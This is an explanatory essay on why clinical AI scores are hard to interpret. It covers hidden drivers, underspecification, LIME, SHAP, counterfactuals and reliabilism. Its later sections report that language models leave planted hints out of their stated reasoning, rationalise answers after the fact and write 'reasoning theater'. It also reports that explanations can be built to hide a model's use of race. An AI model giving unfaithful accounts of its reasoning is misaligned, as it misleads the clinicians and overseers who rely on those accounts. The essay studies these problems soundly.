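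*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that encountered this problem. Its aim was to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A third method, less accurate than the networks, produced rules that people could read. According to one of these rules, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

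Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. If a hospital had relied on this pattern to send asthmatic patients home, it would have withdrawn the care that lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, although they could not see it there. They could have removed it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else needed removing. For instance, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The logistic regression contained the asthma pattern too, but a person could find the weight responsible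 and change it.

This caution lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.77, which means that the chosen model ranks many more patients wrongly, and some of those mistakes could also be fatal. Caruana and colleagues later tried to reduce this loss with a model that adds up a separate, visible curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs. On records of 14,199 patients with 46 inputs, it reached an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a common black-box method. The networks' 0.09 lead came from different data, so this result doesn't show that a readable model could have closed that gap.

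The curves again showed asthma lowering the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more intensive care was responsible for the last two results too. Risk was also lower for patients whose blood urea had not been measured, which the data recorded as zero. Doctors probably do not order the test for people who look healthy, so the driver here is an earlier doctor's opinion of the patient.

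Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the asthma pattern. Those patients had received the same care as patients in the training data, so the pattern made predictions about them more accurate. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurance but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer needs predictions of what will happen under the usual care, and the model predicts that correctly.

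### Equal accuracy, different drivers

Good test results can leave the drivers open even when past treatment has distorted nothing, because many functions may fit the same cases equally well. Suppose the hospital's specialist team has always looked after every patient on ward C and nobody elsewhere. Let *c* be 1 for a patient on ward C. Since *b* and *c* are equal in every past record, these three formulas give every past patient the same score:

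- team formula: σ(−2 + 3a + 3b − 5ab)
- ward formula: σ(−2 + 3a + 3c − 5ac)
- mixed formula: σ(−2 + 3a + 1.5b + 1.5c − 2.5ab − 2.5ac)

The team, ward and mixed formulas have identical accuracy, discrimination and calibration, both on the training data and on any held-out patients from the same period. Then the hospital moves the specialist team from ward C to ward D. For a patient with an abnormal test who remains on ward C, the team formula now gives 0.73, the ward formula 0.27 and the mixed formula 0.50. With a cut-off of 1/3, this patient would stay on the ward under the ward formula and be proposed for transfer under the other two. The evaluation gave no reason to prefer any of the formulas, and an accident of the fitting procedure may have determined which one the hospital bought.

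In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many functions that perform equally well on held-out cases. They retrained models while changing little more than the random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training, and found that models with matching test results could behave very differently under new conditions. A supplier who reports one network's test accuracy is therefore reporting a figure that many other networks would share.

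The move to ward D is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it is now used on. Hospitals change constantly, and most changes don't harm a given model. Someone has to know the drivers to identify the harmful changes in advance. A person who knew that the hospital had the ward formula would have stopped using it on the day of the move. If the hospital had the team formula instead, the move would be no reason to distrust it.

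In practice, two inputs rarely coincide. But if the team and the ward differed for only 10 of 1,000 test patients, the two formulas could disagree about at most those 10, so their accuracies could differ by at most one percentage point. Few developers would choose between models on so small a difference.

The drivers also matter when a hospital tries to repair a model. At the second hospital in the previous section, only 30 in 100 patients with a score of 0.73 deteriorated, possibly because specialists there see almost every patient with an abnormal test but do not record their visits. The formula would then give 0.73 to patients whose actual risk is close to that of the 0.27 group. Subtracting 1.85 from every *z* would correct these scores, but it would also lower the score of a patient with a normal test and a recorded specialist team from 0.73 to 0.30, although such patients may deteriorate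 as often as before.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with nearly equal accuracy disagree about individual people. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) defines it formally. If the most accurate classifier has error rate R_best, the competing models are all those with an error rate of at most R_best + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. Multiplicity exists if at least one competing model labels at least one person differently from the most accurate classifier. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) distinguishes this from cases where the models agree on every prediction and differ only in which inputs they rely on.

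Models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about many people. Suppose the best model classifies 80 of 100 patients correctly and a competitor classifies 79 correctly. With two labels, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the competitor repeats all 20 of the best model's mistakes and adds one, they disagree about one patient. If they share no mistakes, they disagree about 20 + 21 = 41 patients, the maximum possible. Real models fitted to the same data usually share many mistakes, so they usually disagree about fewer. One measure that Marx and colleagues propose, called discrepancy, is the largest share of people on whom any single competitor disagrees with the best model.

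Counting only changed labels can miss some of the disagreement between models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions but estimate one person's risk at 9.3 per cent and 40.0 per cent. The difference would not affect a decision made at a cut-off of one half, but at the hospital's cut-off of 1/3 it would determine whether the person went to intensive care. Competing models can disagree in this way even when they use all the same inputs, which the age model and the test model do not.

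### When the wording is a driver

A language model has no fixed list of inputs, so anything in the text can be a driver, including spelling and tone. Researchers measure sensitivity to wording by rewriting a text, trying to keep its facts unchanged, and comparing the model's answers.

In *The Medium is the Message*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways, such as swapping the patient's gender, making the tone more hesitant or more colourful, and adding typing errors or extra spaces. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Because language models may answer the same question differently when asked twice, the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated a message unaltered.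 Advice about managing at home still changed in about 7 per cent of cases on average, with 13 per cent for colourful language and 6 per cent for extra spaces.

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, but the models wrongly told people to manage at home about 4 percentage points more often. An audit that looked only at accuracy would have missed this. A small language model made the gender and tone changes and classified the answers, and it may have added mistakes. The extra spaces and typing errors came from simple text replacement, so a distorted rewrite can't explain the results for those versions.

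Tone may be relevant, since a doctor might reasonably react to how a patient writes. To examine this, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity*. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. When the cases were rewritten in a colourful tone, its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after rewriting. On these cases, averaged over four kinds of rewriting, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. MedGemma-27B's accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, although it was the least accurate model on the original cases.

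The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged majority on a yes-or-no question doesn't prove that two messages are medically equivalent. None of the five models is recent. In the 2025 study, the rewrites tended to reduce the care that models recommended, but in the 2026 study they often increased recommendations of unnecessary care, so a doctor could not correct for wording by always adjusting the recommendations in the same direction.

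People respond to presentation too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four models answered the same three questions. The models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style, but less sensitive to format. When the students read a machine-written summary, they recommended fewer tests and more care at home. The summaries may have omitted or understated symptoms, which would have given the students some reason to answer differently.

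Wording can change a decision even when the facts stay the same, though facts usually matter far more. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured both effects using complaints from American bank customers. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, regions, levels of education and social classes, and three systems decided on a remedy. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changes in the facts, such as an added documented bank error, than to changes in style. The share of complaints awarded money differed between social groups by at most half a percentage point. Still, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of the time. Outside models flagged some rewrites as altering an important fact, but the disagreement persisted among the rest. A bank that checked only for group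 differences would correctly find them tiny, but would miss that it was paying some customers and refusing others because of their phrasing.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether the way a prompt states a probability changes a model's advice. They gave seven models 240 high-stakes decisions in medicine, finance, careers and law. One version of a prompt might mention a 60 per cent chance of success, and another a 40 per cent chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and their answers to the two versions differed in 32.4 per cent of comparisons. The rate was 33.4 per cent for GPT-5 and 22.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so recent models have the problem too. Only 0.63 per cent of comparisons went from yes to no or the reverse. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" when the prompt stated the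 chance of failure. This is less serious than a reversal, but someone who has asked whether to have an operation may well act differently on the two answers.

There is also evidence of stability. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared original and paraphrased versions of 262 decision prompts, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Across four models, it found no reliable change in how often they put the living creature first. But individual answers could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out, much as the group averages in Priest's study barely moved while single decisions did.

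Asking a model the same question again is a weak check on what drives its recommendation. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models ten times each. Eleven of the models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas, and the models were just as consistent on cases that sharply divided a panel of 25 physicians. A doctor who repeats a question and gets the same answer learns only that the model is consistent for that exact wording. To learn what drives the recommendation, the doctor would have to change something in the text and see whether the recommendation changes.

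Language models can also show interactions like the one in the hospital formula. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer health service from OpenAI with 60 invented cases, each in 16 versions. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the service changed its advice in 13.3 per cent of borderline responses, against 3.3 per cent without such remarks. In cases with one clearly correct answer, the remarks had no significant effect. Adding laboratory values and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 per cent. But in one case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills, and a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none when normal results were added, although normal blood tests are no evidence that a person is safe from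 suicide.

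## Can an explanation supply the missing drivers?

A supplier can keep the classifier unchanged and add software that explains each score afterwards. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation and distinguish it from using a classifier that people can read directly. Such an explanation would help the night doctor if it showed which changes in the record would alter the score.

A second patient has an abnormal blood test and is already under a specialist team. The hospital formula gives this patient 0.27, below the cut-off of 1/3, but would give 0.73 if only one of these facts were different. A patient with neither fact in the record scores 0.12.

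### A simple model around one patient

Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Transparency and Interpretability*, a university course reader, reprint the 2016 paper in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME relies on the fact that a curved function often looks nearly straight close to a single point. The software works in four steps:

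1. It makes variants of the case by removing some of its facts at random.
2. It runs the classifier on each variant and records the score.
3. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the real case.
4. It fits a short linear formula to the weighted scores and displays that formula's coefficients as the explanation.

For the second patient, there are only four records to try. Suppose the patient's own record has a weight of 1, each record with one fact removed has 1/2, and the record with both removed has 1/16. (LIME's weighting formula gives these values for one choice of width.) The best-fitting line then gives each fact a coefficient of −0.31. The sign is right, since removing either fact raises the score. If the software weights all four records equally, each coefficient becomes +0.075 for the same patient and classifier. The first line is also inaccurate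 further from the patient's own record, predicting 0.94 for a patient with neither fact when the classifier gives 0.12.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model curves sharply even near the case. They suggest showing users an estimate of how well the line fits. The method can also fail because of which facts it removes. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of the image, which can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tint covers the whole image.

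### Dividing the score among the inputs

A method that divides a score among the inputs, giving each a share of the credit, is called an attribution method. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The share of input *i*, its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

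*n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that excludes *i*. *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in *S* have the patient's values and the rest are at a baseline. In words, the software starts from the baseline, adds the patient's values one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in score when it adds the value of input *i*.

Take a patient with neither fact as the baseline. The second patient's two facts can then arrive in two orders:

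| Order | Change when the abnormal test arrives | Change when the team arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Test first, then team | +0.612 | −0.462 |
| Team first, then test | −0.462 | +0.612 |
| Average | +0.075 | +0.075 |

The shares add up to 0.15, the difference between the patient's 0.27 and the baseline's 0.12. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up shares in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares account for the whole score, an input missing from the case gets no share, and an input's share never shrinks when the model is revised so that the input matters more.

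If the specialist team left, the score would rise to 0.73 and the system would propose a transfer. A doctor who saw +0.075 beside "specialist team" would probably conclude that the team raises the score slightly and that the score would fall slightly without it. The +0.075 is the team's share of the difference in score between this patient and one with neither fact, averaged over the orders in which the two facts could have been added. The doctor needs to know how the score would change if one fact about the current patient changed.

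The first patient, with an abnormal test and no team, shows the reverse problem. With the same baseline, the explanation attributes the whole 0.61 to the test and nothing to the absence of a team, because the baseline patient has no team either. Yet if a team arrived, the score would fall from 0.73 to 0.27 and the proposal would reverse.

SHAP normally uses the average score over past cases as its baseline. Suppose half of all patients have an abnormal test and half are under a team, independently of each other. The average score is then 0.46, and each of the second patient's facts receives −0.097 instead of +0.075. The sign now happens to match the change the doctor would see if one fact changed, but that change is almost five times as large. A screen that displays shares without the baseline omits information the doctor needs to interpret them.

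### Naming a change that would alter the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a kind of explanation much closer to the doctor's question. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have produced a different result, and the person receiving it does not need to understand the model. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough.

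To find such a change, the software keeps the classifier's parameters fixed and adjusts the inputs x′ to minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pulls the score towards the target y′, and the second, a measure of distance, keeps the altered case close to the real one. The software raises λ until the score is near enough to the target. It also repeats the search from different starting points, which can produce several counterfactuals for the same case.

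The result depends heavily on how the designer measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the closest inputs that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, a simple distance measure produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. A measure that adjusted for how much each input varies between students kept the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

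The counterfactuals for black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the result depends.

Counterfactual explanations are harder to use for images, because the smallest change that makes a network relabel a picture is often barely visible, and the altered picture is not one that a camera would produce. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals are not yet reliable explanations for such data. A commander who asked why the system had classified a vehicle as a tank would learn little from seeing which pixels had been slightly altered.

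On the ward, the method works well for one change at a time. For the first patient, it could correctly show that a normal blood test alone would reverse the proposal, and that a specialist team alone would too. But a doctor who read both statements would expect the two changes together to lower the score further, when in fact the score would return to 0.73.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that users of such explanations tend to assume that the model is monotonic (a given input always pushes the score in the same direction), that the model will stay the same, and that one input can change while the others stay fixed. The third assumption can fail. A loan applicant who needs a higher income might take a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment, another input to the model, so the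 lender refuses them again. An applicant who waits for a pay rise increases both their income and their length of employment, and may need less extra income than the explanation stated.

A counterfactual also describes the score rather than the patient. Entering a specialist team in the first patient's record without calling the specialists would lower the score to 0.27, just as the team's arrival would. The usual software does not produce every kind of counterfactual. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates necessary reasons for a result from sufficient ones, and finds that nearly all existing methods supply a single type of sufficient reason.

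### How general the problem with attribution is

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem behind the misleading +0.075 is not limited to one invented formula. Its theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method's shares add up to the difference between the score and the average score at the baseline. When a model adds up a separate function of each input, a linear method gives each input the share it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties. According to the theorem, someone who sees only the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing when judging whether the score rises or falls with an input, or whether it responds to that input at all.

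Even in a model with one input, an attribution does not show how the score would respond to a further change in that input. Suppose the score depends only on pulse. The baseline patient has a pulse of 60 and a score of 0.2, and the patient on the ward has a pulse of 100 and a score of 0.6. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the two scores, so pulse gets +0.4. Two classifiers could both produce these scores, one with a score that is still rising at 100 and the other with a score that peaked at 90 and is now falling. A further rise in pulse would then raise the first score and lower the second, although the attribution is +0.4 in both cases.

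The theorem's two main assumptions are that the baseline includes cases some distance from the patient, and that the possible models include functions that behave one way near the patient and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and attribution works on them. The theorem also needs inputs that can take more than a few values, so it does not cover the hospital's yes-or-no inputs, although the same failure occurred with them.

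The theorem concerns guarantees, so attributions could still do well on the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain slope of the score sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing, but each pixel counted as a separate input, and few people would ask a system about a single pixel.

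The proposed remedy is to query the model directly instead of inferring how it behaves, by changing the input of interest and running the classifier again. Four runs are enough to determine the hospital formula completely. In a larger example, with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the score can change, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of the effects the user cares about, without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, so the method is feasible for a few suspected inputs but not for a whole medical record.

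*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The hospital's team and ward formulas, which gave every past patient the same score, are an example. A faithful ranking would put the team above the ward for one formula and below it for the other, so the explanation would depend on which formula the fitting happened to produce. A ranking that stayed the same for both formulas would be wrong about one of them.

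One response is to give a single share to a group of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that this can succeed where shares for single inputs fail. A joint share for "team and ward" would be the same under both formulas, but the hospital could not have learned from it what to expect when the team moved from ward C to ward D.

### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of a refused loan, in which the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards refusal in the first and against it in the second.

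Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common and rank in the same positions. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The methods disagreed less on data about criminal defendants, which had only seven inputs, but 10 of the 15 pairs still sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used large patches, while two methods that worked on single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

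Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. The narrow version of LIME gave the second patient's facts −0.31 and SHAP gave them +0.075, and both figures are correct because the methods measure different things. The disagreement becomes a problem when the user does not know what each method measures. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

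Some researchers have tried to train networks so that the methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to let developers adjust the amount of disagreement. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is useful. LIME with equal weights and SHAP with a baseline of neither fact both give +0.075 for the second patient, and both would mislead the doctor.

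### Explanations built to mislead

A supplier who wants to hide a driver can exploit the same freedom. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with law students and a model for bail decisions, which predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released. They asked 47 students which inputs such a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted to see previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two inputs the students wanted.

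They also built three explanations, each a short set of if-then rules that imitated the model. Fidelity, the share of defendants for whom the rules and the model give the same prediction, was between 97 and 99 per cent for all three. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and stated whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
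|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted inputs | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four inputs | 70% |
| Rules with only the two wanted inputs | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the first two rows and the last two is too wide to dismiss. High fidelity did not protect the students because it measures whether the rules reach the same predictions as the black box, not whether they use the same inputs. Other facts about a defendant can stand in for race, so rules that omit race can still match the predictions. In the same way, the hospital's ward formula would match the team formula on every past patient without mentioning the team.

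Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to deceive, and their experiment does not show how often suppliers do so. But an honest developer could produce a similar explanation by accident, since software that selects rules only for high fidelity does not favor those that contain the real drivers. In a further test, six students could question the explanation software, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. The sample is very small, but the result fits the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to put specific questions to the model.

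### What partial explanations are good for

Defenders of these methods mostly accept that an explanation gives an incomplete picture. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals that engineers use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model, and they can be valuable for that purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which patients' identification numbers were strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that used the numbers would score well in testing and fail on new patients. An engineer probably wouldn't notice this from the predictions alone, but would spot it at once after seeing "patient ID" near the top of an explanation. In another example, two classifiers sort documents by whether they are about Christianity or atheism. The one with the higher test accuracy is much worse, which is obvious to a human reader from the words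 it relies on.

An engineer can use an explanation that is sometimes wrong, because they can test a suspicious input by removing it and retraining the model. A doctor on a night shift cannot run that test. Even the engineer cannot use an explanation to rule out a problem. If it lists the patient's identification number, that is a good reason to investigate, but the model may still rely on the number when the explanation omits it.

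Counterfactuals can help the doctor with a narrower task that Wachter and colleagues mention, finding errors in the record. For example, if the record omitted the first patient's specialist team, a note on the screen that the score would be 0.27 with a team would show the doctor which entry to correct. Even an incomplete explanation would be useful for this, whether the team lowers the patient's risk or is only associated with lower risk in the old data.

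### Language models that state their own reasons

A language model can write an explanation in ordinary prose without added software. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Such text is easier to read than a list of coefficients, but it comes from the same process as the answer and may leave out factors that influenced the answer. Researchers call stated reasons faithful if they reflect what produced the answer.

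A common way to test this is to plant a hint. In a typical design, used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), researchers ask a multiple-choice question, note the model's answer, and then ask again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, though a few switches may be chance. The researchers then check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the professor.

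*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes two studies of whether models' explanations reflect what drove their answers. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that cues planted in a prompt could influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues showed in 2025 that models also rationalise answers after the fact under realistic prompts without planted cues. The rate varies widely between commercial models.

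The problem persists in models trained to reason at length. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which two now-old models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. The 2026 paper examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. It compared the model's working, which users often do not see, with the answer shown to them. In 55.4 per cent of cases only the working mentioned the hint, and in 11.8 per cent neither text did. Someone who read only the answer would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. On a ward, the hint might be a consultant's guess in the notes, and the doctor would want to discount that guess if it were the main reason for a recommendation.

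These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two methods to the same outputs. A language model acting as judge rated 69.7 per cent of them faithful, while a combination of keyword patterns and another model gave 82.6 per cent. The methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Anyone comparing models by these rates should first check that the same method produced them.

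*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises the more basic objection that reasoning can mention a hint in a final check without having used it, and can be faithful in other respects without mentioning the hint at all. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", since every explanation omits something. But if a sentence about a professor's opinion would reverse the recommendation, a doctor needs to know that, even if the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

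Other experiments remove material instead of adding it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a study in which Afolabi and colleagues deleted the steps of a model's reasoning about medical questions one at a time. They counted a step as a cause of the answer only if the answer changed without it. The review argues that some intervention of this kind is necessary, because reasoning can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer.

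*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) applied a similar test to the medical concepts that models cited to support their answers. Only 19.2 per cent of the cited symptoms and 31.8 per cent of the cited anatomical findings drove the answer. In one case, the heart abnormalities and underactive parathyroid gland that a model cited affected its answer, but the unusual physical features and the mother's drug use that it also cited did not. The paper advises readers to treat such explanations as hypotheses about a model's reasoning. It also found that one model, MiniMax, was highly consistent although its cited reasons often had little effect, so a stable explanation is not necessarily faithful.

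The low percentages may exaggerate the problem. If a patient has three findings and any two of them are enough for the diagnosis, removing one changes nothing, even though the model used all three. A physician who cited the same three findings would fail the same test. To tell which cited findings the model actually used, researchers would have to remove them in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The test may still be useful to the doctor, who has little reason to confirm a cited symptom if the answer stays the same without it.

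### Reading the model's internals

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer instead of relying on its stated reasons. A technique called probing trains a small classifier to predict something about the model, such as its eventual answer, from these numbers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a 2026 study that used probes to detect what the researchers called "reasoning theater", in which a model's answer is settled early but the model continues to write out steps as if the answer were still open. If a probe can predict the answer before the first step of reasoning, that is good evidence that the later steps did not produce it. A hospital could use such a result to decide to give a model's written reasons little weight.

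A probe detects only what its designers trained it to find. It can show that information is present in the model without showing that the model uses it. To find out whether the model does, researchers have to alter its internal numbers and see whether the answer changes. Many hospitals could not do this with a commercial model because the supplier keeps the parameters secret. Even a successful probe would show the doctor only that the answer was fixed early, not whether a normal blood test would have changed it.

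## Is a good track record enough?

A doctor who cannot find out what drives a score may still have good reason to act on it if the system has usually been right. People rely on watches and weather forecasts in the same way, without being able to explain either. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, a paper on justification in machine learning, argues that people generally think this way about unexplained models, if only implicitly.

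Applied to the hospital, the argument has four premises:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. Tests can show that a process is reliable even if nobody understands how it works.
3. Medicine already relies on treatments that doctors have tested but cannot explain.
4. Human experts, whose advice doctors accept, are not transparent either.

If all of these hold, the doctor may act on the 0.73 without knowing why it is not 0.40.

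### The case for relying on results

Process reliabilism is the view that reliable processes justify beliefs, and its best-known defender is the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A reliable process tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, though it can sometimes err. Goldman compares it to an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a good cup from a reliable one makes another good cup tomorrow more likely, and the customer doesn't need to know how the machine works.

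Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for any person to check. Under their "computational reliabilism", researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. Goldman does not ask anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, and they list four sources of evidence:

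- verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares the results with measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models with different structures produce the same result
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning, but some of the evidence it relies on is weaker there. A climate simulation starts from equations that physicists have tested separately, whereas the hospital's network has only parameters fitted to old records. Verification therefore adds little for the network, and most of the support has to come from validation and history. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence. The team, ward and mixed formulas gave every past patient the same score, which could be mistaken for robustness,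 but they had all been fitted to the same records and disagreed as soon as the specialist team moved.

The most persuasive part of the case is the comparison with drugs, which *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) presents before criticising it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it works. The philosopher Alex John London concludes that patients care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that those models bring other benefits.

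A plausible explanation can also mislead. For decades, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because the accepted theory implied that this would stop the disease from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong, so a doctor who insisted on a plausible mechanism would have chosen the worse operation.

However, the comparison supports relying on a classifier only if it has passed a similar test. A drug trial gives the drug to some patients and not to others, then counts who recovers, but the usual test of a classifier compares its output with old records. Doctors also know a good deal about when aspirin is dangerous. For instance, they know that it can cause bleeding and that they should not normally give it to young children, but the night doctor has no such warnings for the score.

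### What 300 cases can show

Suppose the hospital has checked the system's advice for 300 patients and found no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of 300 correct cases in a row is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a classifier made serious errors in 1 per cent of cases, it would get through 300 cases without one only about 5 per cent of the time, and less often if its error rate were higher. A hospital that has seen 300 such clean cases can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean cases, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 of them. A single serious error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

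The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that future patients will resemble past ones. If the 300 cases are 15 hourly scores for each of 20 patients, the hospital has much less evidence than 300 independent cases would provide. The limit also applies only to the mix of patients tested. If 10 of the 300 had a rare blood disorder, the limit for patients with that disorder is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent.

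Durán and Formanek claim only that a process that is reliable in one situation will very probably be reliable in a similar one, and it is hard to decide what counts as similar. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston. It would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan) reports that models that are impressively accurate under training conditions often fail in unexpected ways once people use them.

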